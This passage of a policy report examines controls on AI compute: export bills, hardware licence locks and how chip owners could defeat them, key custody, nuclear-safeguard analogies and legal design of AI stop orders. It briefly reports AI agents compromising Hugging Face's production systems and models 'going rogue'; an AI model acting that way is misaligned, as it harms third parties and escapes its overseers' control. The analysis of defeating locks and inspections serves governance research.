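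The third measure, the Match Act, would push allied countries to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, so that tighter limits on American chips don't create more business for Chinese chip factories.

A fourth bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay whistleblowers who report export violations. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends it as a further deterrent to smuggling. Paying whistleblowers would fit the evidence well, because people had to build thousands of dummy servers, rent the warehouse and repack the real machines. Any of them could have told Commerce months before an inspector arrived.

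None of these bills would let anyone switch off a chip that has reached the wrong country. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and each chip would have to verify its licence before it could connect.

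## Judging whether a hardware lock will hold

Foster's planned bill would depend on a kind of hardware lock that no company yet sells in an AI chip. The best-known proposal is an offline licence, a signed, expiring permission that the chip checks by itself before running at full capacity. The chip counts its own work, and when the licensed amount runs out, it slows down or stops until the owner gets a new licence.

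A government could use a hardware lock against Heron Mini by licensing only data centres that agree to keep the model off their machines. Before the government relied on the lock, an assessor would need to know who might attack it, whether anyone would notice an attack, who holds the key that signs the licences, whether foreign buyers would accept chips with the lock, and how much of the world's computing power would have it.

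### The attacker owns the chip

Chip security normally protects an owner's secrets from outsiders. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that with a hardware lock, the likely attacker is instead the person who has the chip. Ansari sorts these attackers into three levels.

| Attacker | Likely approach | What the lock must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| A company avoiding fees or reports | Looks for flaws in the chip's software or the licence check | Cheating costs more than complying |
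| A well-funded group in a country that leaves it alone | Attacks selected chips physically, with equipment that anyone can buy | The same, against a larger budget |
| A state with its own chip laboratory | Takes chips apart, or corrupts the design or manufacture of a whole production run | The attack leaves evidence that somebody can find later |

The attacker's fear of discovery matters as much as its budget. A state bound by a treaty might spend heavily to break a lock but want to stay hidden. During a war, the same state might not care who finds out, and a lock that only leaves evidence of tampering would have little effect on it.

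Ansari argues that even a state could not plausibly take apart thousands of chips one by one. That is reassuring about training a frontier model, which requires that many, but much less so about deployment, because eight chips can run an open model with a trillion weights. A laboratory that could unlock ten chips a month could have a copy running in less than a month.

The assessor should ask whether breaking the lock on one chip makes the next one easier to break. If each licence is tied to a single chip, a licence taken from one machine won't work on another. But a flaw in the shared design would let an attacker unlock every chip of that type. Varying the design between models, or replacing it with each new generation, would limit the damage.

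How a lock can fail also depends on its design, as two proposals show. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small locks across each chip, so that defeating one achieves little. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a single supervising processor in a sealed enclosure, which is easier to protect, but an attacker would have to defeat only that processor. Ansari doubts that Petrie's small locks have enough room for the defences they would need against physical attack.

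Whether a lock will hold also depends on what the chip can still do after its licence expires. Ansari describes one scheme in which an unlicensed chip drops to 1% of its performance. That would ruin a training run, but a model that normally writes 50 words a second would still write one every two seconds, which might be enough for somebody planning an attack over several weeks.

### What researchers found in today's protected modes

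Nobody can test a finished lock yet, but commercial chips already have protected computing modes that use some of the same parts. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the mode on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. This mode encrypts the weights, prompts and answers in memory and on the links between chips, so that the company renting out the machine can't read them. Its signed attestation also lets a remote customer check which software the machine has loaded.

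In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), it defeats the latest protected modes from Nvidia, AMD and Intel at low cost. The attacker needs physical access and control of the machine's operating system. After a successful attack, nobody can rely on the machine's signed statements.

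AMD said it had no plans for a fix because its product does not promise to stop physical attacks (The Hacker News, 2025). Intel (2025) took the same position. There was no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research, and the researchers thought software countermeasures would probably be expensive.

The companies' position is reasonable for the product they sell. A bank that rents chips from a large cloud provider can rely on guarded buildings and on a provider with a reputation to lose. A licence lock, however, normally has to hold against an owner who has physical access to the chips and full control of the software. A vendor's assurance that its chips already support attestation is therefore no evidence that a lock would hold against their owner. The Blackwell mode has the same problem, because the customer's check relies partly on a statement signed by Intel's processor.

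A purpose-built lock might still hold despite these results, because its designers could plan for a hostile owner from the start, which the makers of the protected modes did not. But even the proponents of the sealed enclosure expect early versions to compromise on security, and think a high standard of physical protection could take several years to reach.

### Whether tamper-evidence is enough

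*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* defines four levels of protection that sales brochures tend to blur:

- **Tamper-proof** hardware is impossible to alter within the budget of any relevant attacker.
- **Tamper-resistant** hardware is too expensive for some attackers but not for all of them.
- **Tamper-evident** hardware lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that somebody has interfered.
- **Tamper-respondent** hardware reacts to interference, for example by deleting its keys.

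Ansari thinks a hardware lock used against states should be judged by whether it reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals are. Absolute protection is probably unattainable, and a government that has signed an agreement may not want to be caught breaking it.

Tamper-evidence works only if someone inspects the chips. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 locked chips and an inspector examines 50 at random. If the owner has altered 1,000 of them, the inspector has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9^50). If the owner has altered only eight, the chance is about 4%, and the inspector would have to examine about 3,100 chips to raise it to 95%. Inspecting a small sample can therefore expose large-scale cheating, but it would usually miss the one server needed to run Heron Mini.

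If inspections happen every six months, altered chips may run for nearly that long before anyone sees the damage.

The choice of inspector matters too. An auditor paid by the chip seller has a reason to be friendly to it, and prosecutors say one was in the Supermicro case. The host country's own officials may be working for the attacker. Foreign inspectors are more credible, but they need the host's permission to enter, and a state openly breaking the rules would presumably refuse.

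Tamper-respondent hardware avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on inspection visits. Some commercial security modules already delete their keys when they detect an intrusion. The sensors usually need electricity, though, which a chip stored in a warehouse doesn't have. Designers could add a battery, or derive the chip's key from tiny irregularities in the enclosure, so that opening the enclosure destroys the key even with the power off.

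Even rare false alarms can cause problems in a large data centre. With 100,000 chips, a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm per chip per day means about one every ten days. Replacing one chip that often would be tolerable, but if each alarm interrupted a training run across the whole cluster, the operator would soon want the sensors switched off. The enclosure also has to keep tools out while releasing the heat from chips that draw hundreds of watts, and it makes repairs difficult.

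### Who holds the signing key

Whoever holds the private key that signs licences can open even an unbreakable lock. The choice of who holds it should be part of the design from the start, because the chip has to store the matching public key, and some designs fix that key permanently at the factory.

| Key holder | If someone steals the key | If the holder loses it | If someone coerces the holder | If the holder refuses to renew |
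|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chipmaker | The thief can license any of that maker's chips | That maker's chips stop as their licences expire | Its home government can order it to sign or to stop signing | It can cut off a customer over a commercial dispute |
| One government | The thief can license every chip in the scheme | Every chip in the scheme stops | A leader can overrule the officials in charge | It can shut down data centres in other countries |
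| Five governments, any three of which must sign | The thief needs three keys | Licences continue after the loss of two keys | The coercer has to control three governments | Three must refuse before chips stop |
| An international body | The same as for one government, unless the body splits the key | Chips stop in every member country | Its host country or largest funder has the most influence | A deadlock among its members can stop chips everywhere |

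Splitting the key among several governments involves a trade-off that better engineering can't remove. If *n* governments hold keys and *k* of them must sign each licence, a thief needs *k* keys, while any *n* − *k* + 1 governments can block every licence by doing nothing. These two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, so for a given number of governments, requiring more signatures makes theft harder but blocking easier. If three of five must sign, a thief needs three keys, and it also takes three governments to block a licence. If all five must sign, a thief needs all five keys, but any one government can stop every chip in the scheme.

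Requiring signatures from three of five governments looks like the best compromise for exported chips, but it is also the least developed option. Ansari calls joint control speculative and finds no prototype. Nobody has settled which governments would sign, how they would manage their keys, or what would happen if one didn't respond. Signing would also have to be automatic, because Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship about 5.9 million chips in 2026, and licensing them monthly would mean issuing more than two licences every second. In practice, each government would approve a list of chip owners, and the disputes would be about who should be on it.

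The length of the licence determines how long a chip can keep working without renewal. With a 30-day licence, a stolen chip may keep working for a month, but hospitals can also keep using their chips for a month while the key holders are offline or quarrelling. A one-day licence would stop the thief sooner but leave hospitals almost no time before an interruption in renewals affected them.

Theft of the signing key is hard to repair. If the matching public key is permanently built into the chips, the authority can't tell them to stop trusting the stolen key. Spare keys, stored offline and held by different people, would help if the chips could switch to them safely. A weakness in the signature method itself would be worse, because replacing a method built into the circuits can require new hardware.

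### China's suspicions about the H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China under the US export controls. The regulator published no technical evidence, but cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips and claims that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was already mature.

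Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control. Five days after the summons, its chief security officer, David Reber, repeated the denial in a company post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He also argued against adding such controls, saying that hackers and hostile governments would try to use them.

The summons may have been partly a pretext. China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, and Tom's Hardware reports that the country is pushing domestic suppliers to cover up to 80% of demand, while Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero. American restrictions contributed to that fall, so no one can say how many sales Nvidia lost to suspicion alone.

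Still, Nvidia had no practical way to prove its denial even to a sincere buyer, because no customer can search all 80 billion transistors in an H100 for a hidden function. A lock that everyone knows about would be easier to examine in one respect, because its designers could publish the plans of the part that checks licences, as proponents of the sealed enclosure recommend. But the buyer would still need some assurance that the chip they received matched those plans, and would still depend on a foreign key holder to keep it running.

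Americans have rejected something similar. In the 1990s the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which let government agencies access voice messages once they had shown they were authorised. Privacy objections and technical weaknesses kept it from wide use. Americans wouldn't accept their own government's access to their telephones, so other countries are unlikely to welcome an American off-switch in their data centres. Ansari notes that even the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose members consent to inspection, has no power to disable a nuclear plant remotely.

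An allied government might accept chips with the lock if it held one of the keys. China probably wouldn't accept them on any terms Washington would offer. An assessor should therefore count the buyers who would buy from other suppliers as a drawback of the lock.

### How much computing power the lock would cover

A lock built into new chips does not affect chips already sold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that the stock tripled during that year, so about 13 million of them were sold in 2025. According to Epoch AI, quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, 2026 would add about 33 million more, for a stock of about 53 million.

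Suppose every new chip carried the lock from 1 January 2027. No lock will be ready by then, but this example uses that date because the starting stock is fairly well known. If *U* is the unlocked stock and *N* is the total of new, locked chips, the share covered is *N* / (*U* + *N*). With an unlocked stock of 53 million and additions of about 83 million in 2027, the share after one year would be 83 / (53 + 83), or 61%. The other figures below use the same calculation.

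| Assumption | After one year | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All makers take part, additions grow 2.5-fold a year | 61% | 85% | 98% |
| All makers take part, additions stay at the 2026 level | 38% | 56% | 71% |
| Makers of 3% of new computing power stay out, growth as in the first row | 59% | 82% | 95% |
| Only Nvidia takes part, with 60% of new computing power, growth as in the first row | 37% | 51% | 59% |

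None of these figures allows for old chips wearing out, which would raise the shares somewhat. The four-year figure in the first row also needs caution, because it implies a stock of chips about 40 times as large as today's. Epoch AI points out that spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year and may not keep growing so quickly.

The last row shows that a rule for Nvidia alone would not be enough. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of computing power and that Google's and Amazon's own chips provide much of the rest. Both are American companies, so Congress could include them.

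A hardware lock would not cover Huawei's chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, roughly 3% of all new computing power, compared with Nvidia's 23 million. Shortages of advanced memory should keep Huawei far behind until at least 2030. If it had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

But these percentages understate Huawei's importance for deployment. Whether a model will run at all depends mainly on memory, and about 1.2 million of Huawei's 2026 chips have 128 gigabytes each. Eight of them hold 1,024 gigabytes, just enough for Kimi K2's weights at one byte per weight. Those 1.2 million chips could fill about 150,000 eight-chip servers, each able to load a trillion-weight model, although they would run it more slowly than servers with Nvidia's newest chips.

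Many chips can also remain unlocked even when the locked percentage is high. In all four rows, the 53 million unlocked H100-equivalents from before 2027 remain at the end, except those that wear out. If the lock arrived two years later, with additions still growing 2.5-fold, the percentages would be almost the same, but the unlocked stock would be about 345 million. Buyers who wanted to avoid the lock might increase that stock by buying extra chips before it took effect.

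Those old chips would also become more useful, because better software reduces the computing power a given task needs. If the requirement halved every year, a task that takes 1,000 chips today would take about 63 after four years. The unlocked stock could then do 16 times as much of that task, even as its share of the total fell to 2%. Halving is an assumption, and the actual rate varies a lot between tasks. Epoch AI has found that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, partly because of cheaper hardware and competition.

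As models become more efficient, more tasks can also run on chips that a lock might never cover. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* suggests exempting gaming cards so that governments don't monitor ordinary people's computers. The exemption is sensible, but a model with 30 billion weights already fits on a good gaming card, and next year's models of that size will be more capable. Extending the lock to gaming cards would catch some of these models but would also disrupt a great deal of harmless work.

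Some old chips are more worrying than others. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A government can require operator controls from these companies without changing the hardware. If that share still holds, about 15 million of the 53 million unlocked H100-equivalents belong to other owners, including some in China, and a government would need inspectors to find out what those chips are running.

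## Detecting violations by states: what nuclear safeguards do

When the chips belong to another state, inspectors need that state's permission to enter, and no outside court can easily punish a refusal. Governments have worked to control nuclear material under these conditions for decades. Most countries have promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) not to build nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses checks called safeguards to verify that their uranium and plutonium stay in peaceful use.

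Nuclear safeguards detect diversion, the removal of nuclear material from peaceful use, but do not physically prevent it. An inspector who sees plutonium leaving a plant can report it but has no power to stop the lorry. The system relies on deterrence. A government that expects others to find out before it has a bomb may decide not to try.

### From a declaration to the Security Council

The state first declares its nuclear material and the design of every plant that handles it. Iran, for example, has declared 22 facilities and one smaller location, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Each plant's operator keeps a ledger of the material that arrives, leaves and is in stock, and the IAEA compares the ledger with its own measurements.

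Between visits, inspectors rely on seals and cameras. A seal on a container of plutonium is easy to cut, but inspectors can tell that someone has cut it. Ansari recommends the same standard for locks on chips. During a visit, inspectors count items, weigh containers, take samples and compare different sets of records. They also have to expect tricks, and the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary lists several, including borrowing material from another plant for the duration of an inspection and replacing missing fuel with dummy assemblies. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors describe much the same trick with dummy servers.

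Accounting covers only what the state has declared. To look for anything else, inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths, which laboratories test for microscopic particles of uranium and plutonium. These particles are very hard to clean away, and their composition shows roughly what somebody did with the material. Some states also accept an additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

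If a state can't or won't explain what inspectors have found, the IAEA's director general reports this to the agency's 35-country board. The board can vote that the state has broken its obligations and refer the case to the UN Security Council. The council can impose sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto either.

### Eight kilograms and one month

The IAEA has to decide how much missing material matters and how quickly it should notice. It measures material in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. One significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kg.

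The time limit depends on the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb if it had already prepared everything else.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium in a pure compound | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 weeks | One month |
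| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The detection goals come from the 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary, which allows longer goals for states where the agency has found no sign of undeclared material or activities. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) still applies the one-month goal to highly enriched uranium.

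By the agency's own figures, detection within one month is too slow for plutonium metal. A well-prepared state could finish the bomb parts in ten days, and inspectors might not notice for another three weeks. The significant quantities may also be set too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American campaign group, of the plutonium needed for a 20-kiloton weapon, roughly as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb. A highly skilled programme would need about 3 kg and an unskilled one about 6 kg. At 3 kg each, one significant quantity would be enough for two bombs, though some material would be lost in manufacture.

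### What accounting can miss

Inspectors calculate how much material is missing over a period with a simple formula:

missing = (opening stock + arrivals − departures) − closing stock

A plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel might start the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receive 800 kg and ship 750 kg. It should then have 150 kg left. If the operator measures 144 kg, 6 kg is missing.

A gap between the plutonium in a plant's records and the amount measured doesn't prove that anybody took it. The plutonium moves through the plant as liquid and powder, some of it sticks to the pipes, and every measurement is slightly wrong. For this kind of plant, the IAEA expects a standard error of about 1%. On 800 kg of plutonium, that is 8 kg, so a gap of 6 kg is quite ordinary.

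The agency usually sets its alarm so that measurement error alone triggers it no more than 5% of the time. Here, that means a threshold of about 13.2 kg (1.645 × 8). If the state had taken 8 kg, the measured gap would exceed the threshold only about 26% of the time. In the 2001 glossary, 90% is a high probability of detection and 20% is a low one.

If the plant balanced its books more often, say every four months, each period would cover about 267 kg, the standard error would fall to 2.7 kg and the alarm threshold to 4.4 kg. The chance of catching a sudden removal of 8 kg would rise to about 91%. But a patient state could take a third of the 8 kg in each period, and the chance of an alarm each time would again be 26%. A large commercial plant might handle 8 tonnes a year, with a standard error of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. At that scale, inspectors depend heavily on the cameras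 and seals.

Counting is much easier at a reactor, where the fuel comes in separate, identifiable assemblies. None should be missing, and inspectors can demand an explanation if even one is.

### North Korea

Inspectors began checking North Korea's declaration in 1992. The country said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, but the inspectors' samples indicated that it had separated plutonium more times than it admitted. When the IAEA asked to examine two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA's board reported the country to the Security Council in April 1993, and the council then called on it to comply.

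The safeguards had detected North Korea's false declaration within about a year, but what happened next depended on diplomacy. A 1994 agreement with the United States froze the country's plutonium production for eight years. After that agreement collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, withdrew from the treaty the next month and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. It let inspectors return in 2007 and expelled them again in 2009.

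The IAEA has had no access since then and relies on satellite images and public information. The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) reports that the agency observed the construction of an extension to the Yongbyon enrichment plant between mid-September and late October 2026. Satellite images can show a new building within weeks, but they can't measure the uranium inside. In April, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said estimates put North Korea's arsenal at a few dozen warheads, according to Newsmax's *UN Watchdog* (2026).

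### Iran before and after June 2025

Safeguards in Iran worked well and then stopped almost completely. Before June 2025, IAEA staff inspected Iranian sites nearly every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Their main concern was uranium enriched to about 60% uranium-235. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90%. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of this material enriched to 60% on 13 June 2025, and its inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of that, or 98%.

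This was a considerable success, since outsiders knew the size of Iran's most dangerous declared stock to within a few kilograms. But Iran built up that stock while inspectors were watching. It contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

Since February 2021, the inspectors had also been unable to visit the workshops where Iran made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. They could check the centrifuges at declared plants, but they didn't know how many others Iran had made.

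On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its obligations, mainly because it had failed to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined the bombing on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. The one-month check on the highly enriched uranium was overdue by the end of that month and almost 17 months late by early December 2026.

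Iran gradually let inspectors back into most of the undamaged sites, but not the bombed ones. In February 2026, the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic outside the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium. Commercial satellite images showed the vehicles but not what they were carrying. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and inspections stopped. When inspections resumed in June, the IAEA reached only the Bushehr power station. In November, Grossi reported that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material.

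The IAEA board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, 15 months after finding it in breach. Russia, China and Niger voted against the resolution. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* describes concrete measures as unlikely because Russia and China can veto any action. The board had followed the same procedure in 2006, when the permanent members agreed. That referral led to a series of sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

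Iran says that the strikes made safe access to the sites impossible. On 29 November, its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the IAEA can't demand inspections under threat of attack while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). The danger may explain why inspectors can't enter a damaged tunnel, but it is a weaker reason for Iran's failure to send the IAEA a written report on its uranium. However, the governments that bombed Iran might learn from such a report where to find the rest of the uranium. On 19 November, the United States, which took part in the bombing, joined Britain, France and Germany in accusing Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

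Any agreement to inspect AI data centres would raise a similar fear, because a precise list of a country's largest clusters would also be useful to an enemy air force. Negotiators would have to decide how much detail inspectors could share with other governments.

### The coded lock on a nuclear weapon

Nuclear weapons also have a form of enforcement by hardware called a permissive action link, a built-in coded lock that prevents the weapon from arming without the right code. The United States began installing these locks in the early 1960s, partly because it kept weapons in Europe at bases where allied forces might have been able to seize them. Some later versions disable the weapon after several wrong codes.

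The lock is meant to stop a thief, a rogue officer or an ally's soldiers from setting off the weapon. It doesn't stop a president from ordering the weapon's use, and a laboratory with enough time could still take the weapon apart and use its plutonium to build another.

A state accepts the lock on its weapons because its own government holds the codes. The lock gives leaders more control over their forces without giving any to a foreign government. The codes might still not reach the crew when the government wants to use the weapon. Britain's missile submarines don't depend on codes sent from shore, since their crews might have to act after an attack had destroyed the government.

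American bombs stationed in Europe are the closest nuclear equivalent to an exported chip whose key is held abroad. Allied aircraft would carry some of the bombs in a war, but the United States owns them and controls the codes. The allies have accepted this arrangement for weapons they never owned, but a country that has paid for a data centre full of chips would have more reason to object.

A government could sensibly require this kind of lock on its own most dangerous AI models. For example, Marlowe might need codes from two officials before anyone could load Heron without safeguards. That would help against a thief or a disobedient employee, but it would not reassure a rival government, which would have to trust the same officials to withhold their codes.

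### How chips differ from nuclear material

Agreements between states about AI would probably need inspections, and several proposals borrow from nuclear safeguards. Although chips are easier to count than plutonium, their misuse is harder to detect.

| | Uranium and plutonium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | Exact for fuel assemblies, uncertain for liquids and powders | Exact, and a chip can prove its identity with a signature |
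| Concealment | Radiation and stray particles can reveal them | Large clusters give off a lot of heat, but a single server is easy to hide |
| Dual use | Ordinary reactor fuel needs more processing before it can go into a bomb | The same chip can run permitted and forbidden models |
| Ageing | Plutonium-239 takes about 24,000 years to lose half its atoms | Chips wear out or become outdated within years |
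| Speed of misuse | Days to months | Minutes, if the weights are already available |

An inspector could count chips as easily as fuel assemblies, but no one has agreed on what a significant quantity of chips would be. It might be 10,000 or more for training a frontier model, but it would be only eight for running a model with a trillion weights. If the world had 50 million advanced chips and inspectors could account for 99.9% of them, the missing 50,000 would still fill 6,250 eight-chip servers.

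Nuclear inspectors can find traces of uranium after somebody has removed it, but a model leaves no such physical trace in a data centre, so inspectors would need records from the machines. Infrared images may reveal the heat of a large undeclared data centre, as Ansari notes, but they would not help to find an individual server.

Chips are easier to control for training because a hidden stock falls behind each new generation, unlike hidden plutonium, which will still be usable in fifty years. This helps less with deployment, because as models become more efficient, old chips can run more capable ones.

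### Proposals for verifying AI agreements

Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the NPT. Members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that an international AI agency had found compliant with its safeguards. They would also track such chips at home. A government that depends on imported chips would have a strong reason to admit inspectors, because refusing would cut off its supply. The incentive would be weak for a country that makes its own chips.

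*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) focuses more on the supply chain. It describes records that track components and chips from one firm to the next, and inspections of chip factories using cameras and staff interviews. Inspectors would check whether a factory was making more chips than it declared. This could prevent the kind of gap in knowledge that the IAEA has had about Iran's centrifuges. The paper also proposes shared export controls, but describes such an agreement as hard to protect against a member that later decides to break it.

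The strictest proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is a draft treaty with commentary. It would require continuous on-site checks of how declared clusters use their chips, mainly to prevent large-scale training. The commentary cites American nuclear power plants, where the safety regulator stations two resident inspectors at each site. Existing services such as ChatGPT could continue, but a cluster's chips would have to be switched off if the treaty's technical body could not get enough assurance about their use.

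Ansari cites opposing views on whether inspection can work. Baker argues that, with preparation, verifying an AI agreement would be no harder than problems that nuclear arms control has already managed. Mueller argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing", so controlling it would require an unrealistic degree of control over computers in general. Mueller's objection is weaker while frontier training needs huge clusters, but start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights on machines spread across continents. The objection is already serious for deployment, because a single server is enough to run a model.

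Ansari estimates that the spread of chipmaking and distributed training could make hardware controls much harder to impose by about 2032 to 2036. The tools a treaty would need most may not be in wide use before then. Inspectors could start sooner with chip registers and site visits, but they would learn more about how many chips a country has than about what it runs on them.

### How quickly inspectors would have to notice a running model

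Regulators can apply the IAEA's reasoning to AI by asking how long a violation takes to become dangerous. Training a frontier model takes weeks or months. If inspectors visited a declared cluster on one random day in each 30-day period, a 60-day training run would overlap with at least one visit. The inspectors might catch it before the model was finished, if they could recognise a forbidden run.

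Starting a finished model is much faster. If Heron's weights are already on a disk inside the data centre, loading them takes minutes. A detection time based on loading would also have to be minutes, which rules out relying on periodic visits.

The model may take longer to cause harm, depending on what it is doing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face's production systems over about two days. With one random visit every 30 days, inspectors would have about a 7% chance (2/30) of being present during an attack of that length. To raise the chance to 90%, they would have to visit roughly every two days, which is little different from staying permanently. If a state instead used thousands of copies of Heron for a year of weapons research, a monthly visit could still come in time to matter.

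Signed, tamper-evident logs would help inspectors detect short runs after the fact. A visit at the end of the month could reveal a forbidden run from the first week. Detection would come too late for the victim, but a state that expected to be exposed might not start the run. The logs would have to identify the model, which a count of operations alone can't do. Ansari finds that researchers have done almost no work on governing models while they run, so much of the technology for this part of an agreement would have to be developed from scratch.

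Logs also cover only the machines that inspectors know about. An undeclared server could go undetected indefinitely unless somebody reported it or the attack revealed it.

Under the draft treaty's rule about switching off chips, inspectors could check that a declared cluster is off instead of identifying the models it runs. This is far easier, because a cluster draws very little power when it is off. A state could switch it back on within minutes, so the treaty requires continual checks that the chips remain off. The owner would also lose every permitted use of the chips, including any hospital or business service, and few governments would accept that unless their rivals had to do the same.

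## Deciding who may order a stop and how it can be challenged

Like a shutdown under a treaty, a national stop order can interrupt hospitals and businesses, and officials may give one by mistake or out of spite. A law that creates the power has to settle six things:

- who may give the order
- what evidence they need
- how much of the system they may stop
- how long the stop lasts
- how the company and its customers can challenge it
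- who pays if it was a mistake

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that lawmakers want kill switches even though it is "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. They also cite a poll in which half of US adults said AI development should pause. Under such public pressure, Congress could easily create a shutdown power before answering those questions.

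### Three proposals and the June order

Lieu and Moran, the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act, want to give the Secretary of Homeland Security an emergency power. In *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, published by his office, Lieu says the government needs clear authority and a clear process to shut down rogue models. The bill's process favours speed. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the request fails if the Secretary does not answer within five days. This first review may therefore take a week, and it is done by the same official who gave the order. The company can also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule. The bill does not let customers use either route.

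Anthropic objected to the June order, but its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* supports a power to block unsafe deployments under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic (2026) set out options for such a process that month in its *Advanced AI Framework*. An agency could act if a developer had skipped required tests or reports, if the outside evaluator was unqualified, not independent, or given too little time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. To limit abuse, Congress could make the agency ask a court for any remedy. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, the agency could act first, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

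In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's chief executive, Amodei, would allow stop orders only for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He compares this power to the US aviation regulator's authority to ground unsafe aircraft.

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes an independent review agency whose leaders serve fixed terms. Its remedies would become stricter as the danger increased. A narrow jailbreak might call for a patch and monitoring, while a model that gave attackers moderate help would face narrower access and more logging. If attackers could bypass the safeguards on a high-risk capability, the agency could impose temporary restrictions. Only an acute threat to national security would justify an emergency order. The agency would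 spend up to 72 hours checking the claim before issuing a temporary order, and would then have to give the company a written decision within 30 days.

| | June 2026 order | Kill Switch bill | Anthropic's options | Rasser's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting Commerce and the intelligence director | An agency, perhaps only through a court | An independent agency |
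| Evidence | No published standard | An incident has occurred | One of four listed violations | A finding that outsiders have validated |
| Scale | All foreign users | In proportion to the incident | From fines to limits on models already in use | From a patch to an emergency order |
| Length | Until further notice | No expiry date | Emergency orders lapse unless a court upholds them | Lapses if the agency misses a deadline |
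| Challenge | No special procedure | The Secretary, then an appeals court | Fast-track court review | Court review |

The report from Amazon's researchers that led to the June order is a useful test of these designs. The Kill Switch bill would not have helped, because no incident had occurred. Under Anthropic's strictest option, the agency could not act on its own view of the risk and would have had to wait for a formal assessment to confirm Amazon's findings. This restriction, in which Anthropic has an obvious interest, would protect developers from rash officials, but it would also protect a developer whose evaluator had missed something.

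Rasser's 72-hour review fits the case best. The agency would check one specific claim against results it already held from a review before release. That is Rasser's answer to sceptics, who ask how anyone can judge a frontier model in three days when developers test their own for months. The check seems feasible for a claim about software flaws, given enough staff, but the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which Rasser wants to build on, has only about 30 people.

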